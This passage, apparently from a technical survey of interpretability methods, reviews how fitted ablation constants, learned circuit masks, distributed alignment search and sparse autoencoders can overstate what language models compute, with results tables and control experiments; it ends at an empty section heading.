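They also used a learned mask to search for circuits. The mask records which of the model's 32,491 connections to keep, and training adjusts it so that both the loss and the number of connections stay low. In the optimal version, training fits the replacement constants at the same time. With 1,000 connections, the resulting circuits had 32% lower loss than circuits found and tested with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling.

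Under optimal ablation, the hand-made IOI circuit was also close to the best circuit of its size, which had 29% lower loss. Under the other methods, the search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% lower loss than the hand-made one. Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is the better metric because the hand-made circuit, which probably contains the important components, scores closer to the best under it. But the fitted constants could also narrow the gap by compensating for connections that the hand-made circuit leaves out.

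Fitted constants also gave sharper results when Li and Janson looked for the layers that recall facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, in the larger GPT-2-XL. The usual method adds noise to the subject's tokens, restores a few layers to their original values and measures how much of the lost probability returns. With noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. With a fitted constant in place of the subject, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. Li and Janson fitted the constant to make the restored model as accurate as possible, which pushes this score up. But fitting could equally have raised the score at other layers, and around layers 15 to 23 the average recovery was only 1.7%, against 7.0% with noise, so fitting doesn't produce a high score at every layer.

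### A lens built from constants

Li and Janson also use their method as a lens. To read the last token's activation at layer ℓ, they replace the output of every later attention layer at that position with a fitted constant and let the later MLPs run as usual. The constants cut off further information from other positions.

The constant-attention lens has far fewer trained numbers than the tuned lens. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 coordinates, so the lens has at most 48 × 1,600 = 76,800 constants. The tuned lens needs a matrix and a vector for each layer, or about 2.56 million numbers per layer. Yet the constant-attention lens was much closer to the model's final output. Its loss fell below 0.01 at around layer 35, which the tuned lens's loss never did. Li and Janson also altered the activation along directions that mattered to each lens. At every layer, the constant-attention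 lens better tracked the size and direction of the resulting changes in the model's output.

But the number of trained parameters doesn't reliably indicate how much a lens can compute. The tuned lens is an affine map, so it can't calculate the XOR of two bits. The constant-attention lens can, because it includes all the later MLPs. These MLPs belong to the target model, but the computation they perform needn't have happened by layer ℓ. The low loss at layer 35 is good evidence that the last token's activations by then contain nearly all the context they need, but it doesn't show that the model has already computed its answer.

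### When a constant supplies the usual answer

A constant can contain information about the task even though it contains none about the particular prompt. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly and with certainty, and 90% of the answers are "yes". One component alone determines the answer, writing +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". If a constant replaces its output, the model gives "yes" the same probability on every prompt. As with the French prompts that the tuned lens couldn't tell apart, the loss is lowest when this probability equals the answer's frequency, which here is 0.9 and gives an average loss of 0.47 bits. The ablated model now answers "yes" every time and is right 90% of the time, so the component seems to matter little, although it is the only one that distinguishes the answers. Mean ablation probably has the same problem, since the component's average output is 0.8,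 close to its value for "yes". Resampling keeps 82% accuracy (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Only swapping in the value from a question with the opposite answer reduces accuracy to zero.

A constant that gave both answers a probability of one half would have a loss of one bit, 0.53 bits more than the optimal constant. Li and Janson would count the difference as spoofing, but it is equally true that the optimal constant reduces the loss by that amount because it supplies the frequencies of the answers. Splitting the results by answer shows the problem, because the ablated model gets every "yes" right and every "no" wrong. Balancing the two answers before fitting the constant also helps.

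For a circuit, the matching control is an empty circuit with fitted constants. The experimenter ablates every component and fits all the constants again, since the best values depend on what else is still running. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, build an empty circuit into their definition of faithfulness. If m is the performance measure, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the empty circuit, then

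$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

In the yes-or-no example, a circuit with 93% accuracy has a faithfulness of only 0.3, because the empty circuit already reaches 90% and the full model reaches 100%.

In a related control, Li and Janson fitted constants around random circuits of 400 to 500 connections. The table gives the loss on IOI.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Counterfactual |
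|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.529 | 6.527 | 2.723 | 4.264 |
| Found by the search | 0.264 | 1.779 | 0.176 | 0.191 |

Fitted constants lowered the random circuits' loss by 40% compared with means, so they contribute something regardless of what the circuit contains, but the random circuits still came nowhere near performing the task. Li and Janson trained these constants for only 200 batches, against 10,000 in a full run, though a smaller test suggested that more training would help the random circuits little. IOI is also a favourable case because the right name changes from prompt to prompt, so no constant can supply it. A task with one dominant answer would be a harder test.

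### How the choice changes the conclusions

*MIB* compares ablation methods in edge attribution patching, an algorithm that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. For most tasks, the score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 across many circuit sizes, so lower is better. The last column is for a model trained to contain a known circuit, and its score is the AUROC for identifying that circuit's connections, so higher is better.

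| Ablation used to find the circuit | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Fitted constants | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| None (random circuit) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Counterfactual ablation performs best in the first three columns, by a wide margin on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues say this advantage was to be expected, because they also used counterfactual ablation to test the circuits. In the one column with a known answer, counterfactual ablation performs worst of the three, though the differences are small. The benchmark also doesn't test Li and Janson's full method. To save computing time, Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants in advance to predict the right answers, instead of fitting them together with the mask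 to match the model's output.

Average scores can also hide what a circuit does when the model makes mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits choose the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. They used two tasks, IOI and Docstring. GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts wrong. In Docstring, a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and it got 35% of prompts wrong. The table gives results for the hand-made IOI circuit and for a Docstring circuit found by an algorithm.

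| Circuit | Replacement | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right (%) | Agreement when the model is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5 | 15.2 |
| IOI | Paired prompt | 0.644 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| IOI | Fitted constants | 0.906 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| Docstring | Mean | 0.651 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Docstring | Paired prompt | 0.842 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Docstring | Fitted constants | 1.043 | 89.9 | 60.0 |

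With fitted constants, the IOI circuit reproduces essentially all of the model's correct answers but only a tenth of its errors. The Docstring circuit's faithfulness rises from 0.651 to 1.043 with no change to its connections. Zhang and colleagues tested eight circuits on these two tasks. Fitted constants gave higher agreement than means on correct answers for all eight circuits, but on errors for only four. This would be expected if the constants partly encode the usual outcome, because correct answers are the majority in both tasks and so dominate the loss used to fit the constants.

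The missing errors on IOI seem to depend on computations outside the circuit. Zhang and colleagues restored 63 attention-head outputs at particular positions. This raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 points. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3%. A fitted bias towards the repeated name, the counterpart of a constant that writes "yes", reached 20.4%. This control measures how many errors a circuit could match just by giving the wrong name more often.

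### What a learned mask can build

An ablation can be trained by learning which components to remove, as well as by fitting the constants that replace them. Even if every removed component is set to zero, the optimiser has a great deal of freedom in choosing which ones to remove. In a network of 10,000 nodes, specifying which 10 to keep takes about 111 bits, and specifying which 30 takes about 291. The learned mask is therefore a trained tool with its own description length, and it may select a combination of components that performs the task in a way the intact model never does.

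This possibility matters for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which trains language models with most of their weights forced to zero. Leaving few connections is meant to make each circuit small enough to read. For each task, a learned mask removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss low, and sets the removed nodes to their mean values. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the model needs them.

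A 2026 replication trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed most of this, though the size advantage was smaller on one of its three tasks. The circuits also looked interpretable. The replication switched from mean ablation to zero ablation because zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits. This left no fitted constants, so any contribution from fitting had to come from the mask. Several tests suggest that this contribution was large.

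In one task, the model reads a phrase like "when Rita went home," and should continue with "she" or "he". The researcher replaced the right answers with nonsense, making the target "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A mask with about 30 nodes reached over 95% accuracy on this nonsense task, while the real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. This is in effect a control task for masks that compares circuit size instead of accuracy, and the real task passes because it needs a smaller circuit. But the nonsense circuit is still tiny, so a small circuit with high accuracy isn't good evidence that the model uses that circuit to perform the task. The task had only ten names, so remembering which of the two words goes with each name takes at most ten bits, far fewer than the choice of nodes provides.

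Some nodes changed roles once the mask removed the others. One node responded to male names in the original model and to female names in the pruned one. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. In the pronoun circuit, an attention head attended back to the name in the original model but to every word equally in the pruned one. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept were active almost only on names. An explanation based on this circuit would therefore miss how the original model finds the name.

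The last test used sentences with two names, where the pronoun should match the first. During pruning the two names always had opposite genders, so "match the first name" and "choose the opposite gender from the second name" gave the same answers. When both names had the same gender, the original model gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81 on average. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached a low enough loss to count. Many of the resulting pruned models gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, which means they followed the second-name rule even though the original model mostly matched the first name.

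These results weaken an argument that Li and Janson make for their own method. They accept that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model didn't use for the task, but think it unlikely that a model has many dormant mechanisms. The nonsense task suggests that a mask can form a mechanism from parts that serve other purposes, without needing a dormant one. The two studies used different models and replacements, so this doesn't show that Li and Janson's circuits are wrong. But their random-circuit control can't rule out that they are, because it fitted constants for the random circuits without searching over masks.

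Beating random circuits is also a low bar, because a circuit can do so simply by containing parts that the model needs for everything. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits did better than each of 100 random sets of connections of the same size. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani found that for most of six tasks, ablating a task's circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 or 5.4 points of accuracy, depending on how they found the circuits, which consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Li and Subramani used zero ablation, and mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

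A stronger control runs the same mask search on a network with random weights. Earlier work on image recognition found that random networks can perform well when only a mask is trained, in which case all of the learning is in the mask. In a circuit study, this control would show how small and accurate a circuit the search can find in a network that has learned nothing.

Normalisation can make a small circuit appear to have the same effect as a much larger one. Suppose 50 nodes each write 0.2 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10 in a residual stream of length 100. A mask keeps five of them, for a total of 1, and removes so much else that the stream's length falls to 10. The final normalisation divides by the length, so the right answer gets 0.1 in both cases. The replication tested a proposed fix in which the pruned model has to use the original model's scaling factors.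 Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On the two-name task, they generalised better than before in the larger model but worse in the smaller one, so normalisation was at most part of the problem.

Another proposal is to vary which nodes outside the circuit get ablated. If a mask always removes all of them, it can succeed by choosing nodes to remove whose effects cancel. Ablating a different random subset each time keeps the mask from relying on this cancellation, because the circuit has to work whichever of the other nodes are present. A stricter version lets an adversary choose the subset that does the most harm. The adversary needs limits, because if it can choose a different subset for each input, it may break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. Researchers who split a model's weights into simpler parts already train against an adversary like this, and they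 make it use one choice for a whole batch of inputs.

The failures concern the pruning, not the sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, including some from the same story models, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. Circuits built from transcoder features, a kind of sparse dictionary, may also be less prone to these failures, because their pruning doesn't directly minimise the task loss.

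## Learned maps between a network and a hypothesised algorithm

A circuit identifies the components that take part in a task, but not what they compute. Causal abstraction tests claims about that computation. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, proposes where the network stores each variable, and checks whether changing it there has the same effect as changing it in the algorithm.

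### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Suppose a task's input is four numbers, w, x, y and z. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match (w = x and y = z) or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. One natural algorithm first computes E₁, which is true when w = x, and E₂, which is true when y = z. It then answers "yes" if E₁ and E₂ are equal. A network could give all the right answers without computing E₁.

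An interchange intervention tests for E₁ with two inputs, a base and a source. For example, the base could be (3, 3, 5, 8), where E₁ is true and E₂ is false, and the source (2, 7, 4, 4), where E₁ is false and E₂ is true. The answer to both is "no". If the algorithm runs on the base but takes E₁ from the source, both variables are false and the answer becomes "yes". The experimenter then does the same to the network by recording the part of the source's activation that supposedly holds E₁, writing it into the base's run and letting the later layers finish. If the network answers "yes", that supports the hypothesis, because the answer can't have been copied from either original run.

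Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base-source pairs (b, s) on which the network N and the algorithm A agree after the swap:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{E_1 \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{E_1 \leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

If the base and source inputs have the same E₁ in half the pairs, a swap that does nothing scores 50% on a network that solves the task.

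### Learning where the variable is

The simplest approach is to look for E₁ in individual neurons, but a network may spread it over several. Let e₁ be +1 if w = x and −1 if not, and let e₂ do the same for y and z. Suppose a layer has two neurons with the values (e₁ + e₂, e₁ − e₂), and the later layers answer "yes" when the first value is larger in absolute value than the second. The base above gives (0, 2) and the source gives (0, −2). Swapping in the source's value for the first neuron leaves (0, 2), and doing so for the second instead gives (0, −2). The network still answers "no" after either swap.

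The swap works along a diagonal direction. For a direction v of length 1, it changes the base's activation to

$$h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

With v = (1, 1)/√2 the result is (−2, 0), and the network answers "yes".

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, learns such directions. It rotates the activation with a matrix R, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. The network stays frozen while gradient descent adjusts R to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's, with cross-entropy (CE) as the loss:

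$$\min_R \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\big(A_{E_1 \leftarrow s}(b),\; N^{R}_{E_1 \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the equality task, using random vectors of four numbers in place of single numbers. They tested three algorithms that all solve the task. The table gives the best IIA of three runs with eight swapped dimensions, measured on the same data used to train the rotation.

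| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The first object itself | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

A search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60 for both equalities in layer 1, so the rotation found something this search missed.

### Why a successful swap isn't enough

Perfect IIA doesn't show that the network has compared w with x by that layer. Suppose an activation just holds copies of all four numbers. Swapping in the source's copies of w and x turns the base into (2, 7, 5, 8). The swap succeeds because the later layers can still compare the numbers in each pair and output "yes", since both pairs are unequal.

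Geiger and colleagues checked for this by learning a second rotation inside the directions they had found for the left equality, to see whether part of them held the first object alone. IIA was about 0.51, so the network does seem to store the comparison itself. They also tested whether BERT represents entailment between words, as when "dog" entails "mammal", and found directions in layer 9 with an IIA of 1.00. But part of that space worked as a representation of a single word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the directions stored the identities of the two words together, rather than the entailment relation.

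The other problem is that DAS is fitted. Swapping a whole activation involves no training, but DAS searches for directions along which swaps succeed, so their success is partly a product of the search. The same is true of fitted ablation constants and learned masks. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They present the experiment as a check that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour from random structure. The rise also shows that a learned rotation can produce some of the behaviour when there are enough random directions to search, and language models have thousands of dimensions.

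### Maps of any form

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function. They proved that such a map can then align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
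- Different inputs always have different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place and leave at least one neuron per layer unused.
- The network solves the task.

The equality task roughly shows why this works. A flexible map can put E₁ on one new coordinate and a code for the whole input on the others. After the swap, the coordinates stand for "E₁ is false" and "the input is (3, 3, 5, 8)". No real input produces that combination, since 3 equals 3, so the map can turn it into any unused activation that makes the network answer "yes". A map that does this for every pair has perfect IIA, but only by acting as a lookup table that supplies the answers itself.

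Because of the last assumption, the theorem doesn't cover networks that fail the task, but the experiments do. Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with invertible neural networks of increasing size. On the equality task, rotations reproduced the earlier pattern, in which IIA falls in the deeper layers. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect at every layer for the algorithms that use equalities, so the apparent finding that the variables are in layer 1 disappeared. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

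They then used IOI, the task of choosing the name that isn't repeated, on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's variable was the order of the names, "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task, but the non-linear map aligned the algorithm with every model, and the alignment was perfect when the models' weights were random. A model can fail the task and still have perfect IIA because IIA counts only runs with a swap, in which the map helps determine the output. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step. Rotations had near-perfect IIA only on the fully trained model.

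The dilemma in the title is that rotations may miss variables a network stores non-linearly, but a map flexible enough to find them can also find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues point out that this repeats the unsettled argument over probe capacity, and that one earlier benchmark had already applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to alignment maps.

### Testing the map on new data

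The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, and suggest requiring maps to work beyond their training data. When they used different names for training and testing on IOI, the non-linear map's IIA was low. Its perfect scores had depended on the same names appearing in both sets, much as a probe can do well on a control task because the same words appear in training and testing.

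New names are therefore a good test for lookup tables, but they don't rule out a map that has learned the task. The map that scored 80% on the random equality network was tested on held-out examples made of random vectors, which a lookup table couldn't have covered. It had probably learned to compare the vectors itself, like the two-unit probe that computed XOR.

### A direction that opens a dormant pathway

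Even a single direction that works on new data can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how with a tiny network, restated here in terms of e₁. Its three hidden units have the values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (e₁, 0, e₁), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals e₁. The first unit tracks e₁ but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but dormant, since it is always zero, so only the third carries e₁ to the output.

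The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out the third unit. Swapping along it from a source with e₁ = −1 into a base with e₁ = +1 changes (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1), and the output becomes −2 + 1 = −1, as if the swap had changed e₁. Along this direction, the two inputs differ only in the disconnected unit, and the swap moves part of that difference onto the dormant unit, a route the network never uses on its own.

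Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on IOI. In the hand-made circuit, heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but contributes almost nothing. Its hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output has 768, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden layer (the null space) can't affect the output. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name position in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The first column of the table shows how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names the swap removed. Above 100%, the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The second column shows how often the swap flipped the model's prediction.

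| What they swapped | Logit difference removed (%) | Predictions flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Fitted MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Fitted residual direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

(For the residual stream, which has no true null space, they counted the directions that the three main name-reading heads ignore.)

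Swapping only the MLP direction removes nearly half the logit difference, although swapping the whole MLP removes none of it. Most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. The direction generalised to test sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, but it was still misleading. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they also found a direction with an even stronger effect.

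They concede that the MLP may actually hold name position in two subspaces whose effects normally cancel. They think this unlikely, partly because the same argument would apply to every MLP between two communicating components. They recommend fitting directions in the residual stream, because later layers can't bypass it, and checking by other means what those directions do.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the inventors of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real activations also vary in null-space directions, so a faithful direction will often have a null-space part. Their example is the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees produces the network's output. When they remove this unit's null-space part, the swap keeps only 20% of its effect, so the test would reject a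 good explanation.

That 20% arises because they did the swap with the remaining vector, which has a length of about 0.45, without rescaling it to 1. Rescaling restores the full effect, making the activation (1, −0.8, 0.6) and the output −1, although they say it would make the problem worse. It also restores the full effect for the misleading direction, because the output of a single-output network depends on only one direction. So the null-space test doesn't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one here, which still supports their broader point that the test doesn't define an illusion.

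Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They count a direction that flips only 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything. A swap that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the logit difference without changing any prediction. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components of a circuit often contribute to one signal, so half the difference is a lot for a single component. On a second task, recalling facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. The objection is stronger here, because fitting to one pair can yield a direction that simply produces the source's answer, which is little evidence about DAS trained on many examples and tested on others.

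The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 than their papers' titles suggest, since both place the name-position variable in the residual stream. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, IIA for that variable was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues show that a fitted swap can change the output substantially through a component that doesn't normally carry the variable. Wu and colleagues show that a large null-space part doesn't prove that this has happened, and that IIA would not have given a false alarm in this case.

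IIA is sometimes less reliable. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) use maps that rotate the activation and then apply an invertible linear map to only two of the rotated coordinates. These maps can stretch as well as rotate, so they can join a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated one that steers the output. They prove that this is possible whenever the inputs are well enough separated, and that a similar result holds for rotations alone under stricter conditions.

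Their first test used a rule that no competent model follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. In Pythia-1b, swapping the learned "gender" variable strongly shifted the model between "is" and "are" on held-out sentences. Rotations had a weaker effect. The model treats gender and verb number as separate matters, so it is hard to call this result a discovery about distributed representations, as Wu and colleagues might. The model's ordinary output also shows that it doesn't follow the rule, since it doesn't write "the woman are".

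The second test is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B might store whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. Rotations fail to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map finds one that controls the tens digit. Deleting the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore hardly needs these two dimensions, unless other components make up for the loss. The map's geometry also suggests that the model hardly uses them, because the inputs lie in a region where the swap changes nothing and the intervention has to push them out of it. In real subject-verb agreement, each input already lies in the region that produces its own output.

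### What linearity assumes

A rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it along fixed directions, so that changing its value moves the activation in much the same way whatever else the input contains. Networks store some variables differently. For example, researchers have found numbers arranged on a helix and days of the week on a circle. A failed rotation is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent, and the missing carry variable in Llama may have a non-linear form.

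Restricting maps to rotations is a convention, chosen because it limits what the map can contribute. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, which has to cover what would happen if things were different. Rotations and non-linear maps can both be used to predict what would happen under swaps, so the definition alone gives no reason to prefer one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents a variable.

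A restricted map can still detect something about the network. On the largest Pythia model, the IIA of rotations rose with the model's accuracy during training, while the eight-layer map scored the same before and after training. The rotations were therefore responding to something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues say this result inclines them towards linear representations, but they can't formally justify that intuition. They also found that the IIA of rotations sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

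## Sparse dictionaries and their random baselines

An alignment map can only test for variables a researcher has already specified, whereas researchers use sparse dictionaries to discover variables nobody has specified. Dictionaries are trained without labels, so a control task has no labels to randomise. Researchers have instead built two baselines. One trains the dictionary on a network with random weights, as earlier work did with probes, and the other fixes part of the dictionary at random values.

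### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature is a direction, and only a few are active at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation x as a sum of feature directions f_j with mostly zero coefficients a_j:

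$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

An SAE tries to recover both from x alone. Its encoder computes a value for each latent, and its decoder adds up the latents' directions, weighted by those values:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function f sets most values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and there are usually many more latents than coordinates, for example 73,728 latents for activations with 2,304 coordinates. Training minimises

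$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, and a larger λ makes the code sparser. Some newer designs control sparsity directly. TopK keeps only the k largest values, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

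This loss doesn't depend on what the model does with x, so an SAE can find sparse structure that the model didn't compute. Some of it may come from the text, because most words and topics are rare. Suppose the input vectors are sparse sums, x = Ds. A layer with a random weight matrix W turns them into Wx = (WD)s, a sparse sum with the same coefficients. A dictionary trained on the output can then recover the structure of the text even though the layer is untrained. The code's sparsity isn't evidence either way, because the penalty or the TopK rule makes the code sparse for any data.

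### Automated interpretability scores

Tens of thousands of latents are too many to interpret by hand, so researchers use language models to describe and score them. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini is given up to 15 of the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then uses only the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the latent. Half of them do, and the latent's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

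In one common variant, "detection", the second model decides whether a passage contains any token that activates the latent. In another, "fuzzing", some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones that activate the latent.

All of these scores measure how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. A latent that responds only to the word "papers" can score almost perfectly, even if the model does nothing with that word beyond passing it along.

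### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions and a control:

- "Step 0" is the model as it was before any training.
- The second version replaces every weight with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that matrix.
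- The third does the same but keeps the trained embeddings and unembeddings.
- The control keeps the trained weights but gives every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so that "papers" has a different vector each time it appears.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described and scored 100 latents sampled from each SAE. On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The trained and random versions were also broadly similar in explained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs) and in the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions. The gap in interpretability scores was wider in the smallest models.

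A random network gives each word a consistent vector, just as the untrained LSTM did for part-of-speech probes. This consistency seems to be enough for an SAE to find latents that a language model can describe. The control has trained weights but removes the consistency, and its scores fall sharply.

A measure that does separate trained from random models is how many different tokens a latent responds to. Heap and colleagues added up each latent's values by token over its most activating passages, turned the totals into shares p_t, and computed the entropy:

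$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of zero, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. The control's latents had high entropy at every layer but low interpretability scores, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and a high score, meaning that a single description covered the many different tokens they responded to.

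The appendix also shows how a description can make a latent seem more abstract than it is. According to its description, one latent in layer 12 of a random network responds to adjectives of size and to nouns for the things they describe, but the active token in all three listed examples is "small". A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* made a similar point about the sampled random latents, which were active on single tokens. The commenter accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring pipeline, relaying replies from other researchers.

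The pipeline is also insensitive to SAE quality. Heap and colleagues trained a very small SAE on Pythia-1B, with twice as many latents as coordinates and only four active at a time. It reconstructed activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its interpretability scores were similar.

Some of the sparse structure may not come from the text. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of data through a small random network, one built from sparse features and one drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The inputs differed greatly in how sparsely an SAE could encode them, but the outputs differed only slightly, so the random layers had apparently created some sparse structure. The researchers leave open whether the text or the random layers matter more in transformers. They conclude that a high average score isn't evidence that SAEs find anything learned in trained models, but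 they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing learned.

### High reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data, where the true features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, and counted how many true directions had a close match among the learned directions.

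| Data | SAE | Explained variance | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features equally common | TopK | not stated | 99.9% |
| All features equally common | BatchTopK | about 0.67 | 3 of 3,200 |
| A few common, most rare | TopK | 0.71 | 43% |
| A few common, most rare | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 0.71 | 7–9% |

(JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a design with nested dictionaries, also recovered almost nothing when all features were equally common.)

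Recovering only 7–9% of features while explaining 71% of the variance is less surprising given how unevenly the features occur. In the second kind of data, their frequencies range from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, and the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all occurrences. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively these common features, which may account for much of the variance they explained.

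The result for equally common features is stronger evidence because no small group of features dominates. BatchTopK still explained two thirds of the variance while finding almost none of the right directions, and the TopK result shows that the features can be recovered from the data. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the true features, even when they exist and the SAE has the right size. For an auditor, missing the rare features may matter most, since a dangerous behaviour could well depend on one.

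### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

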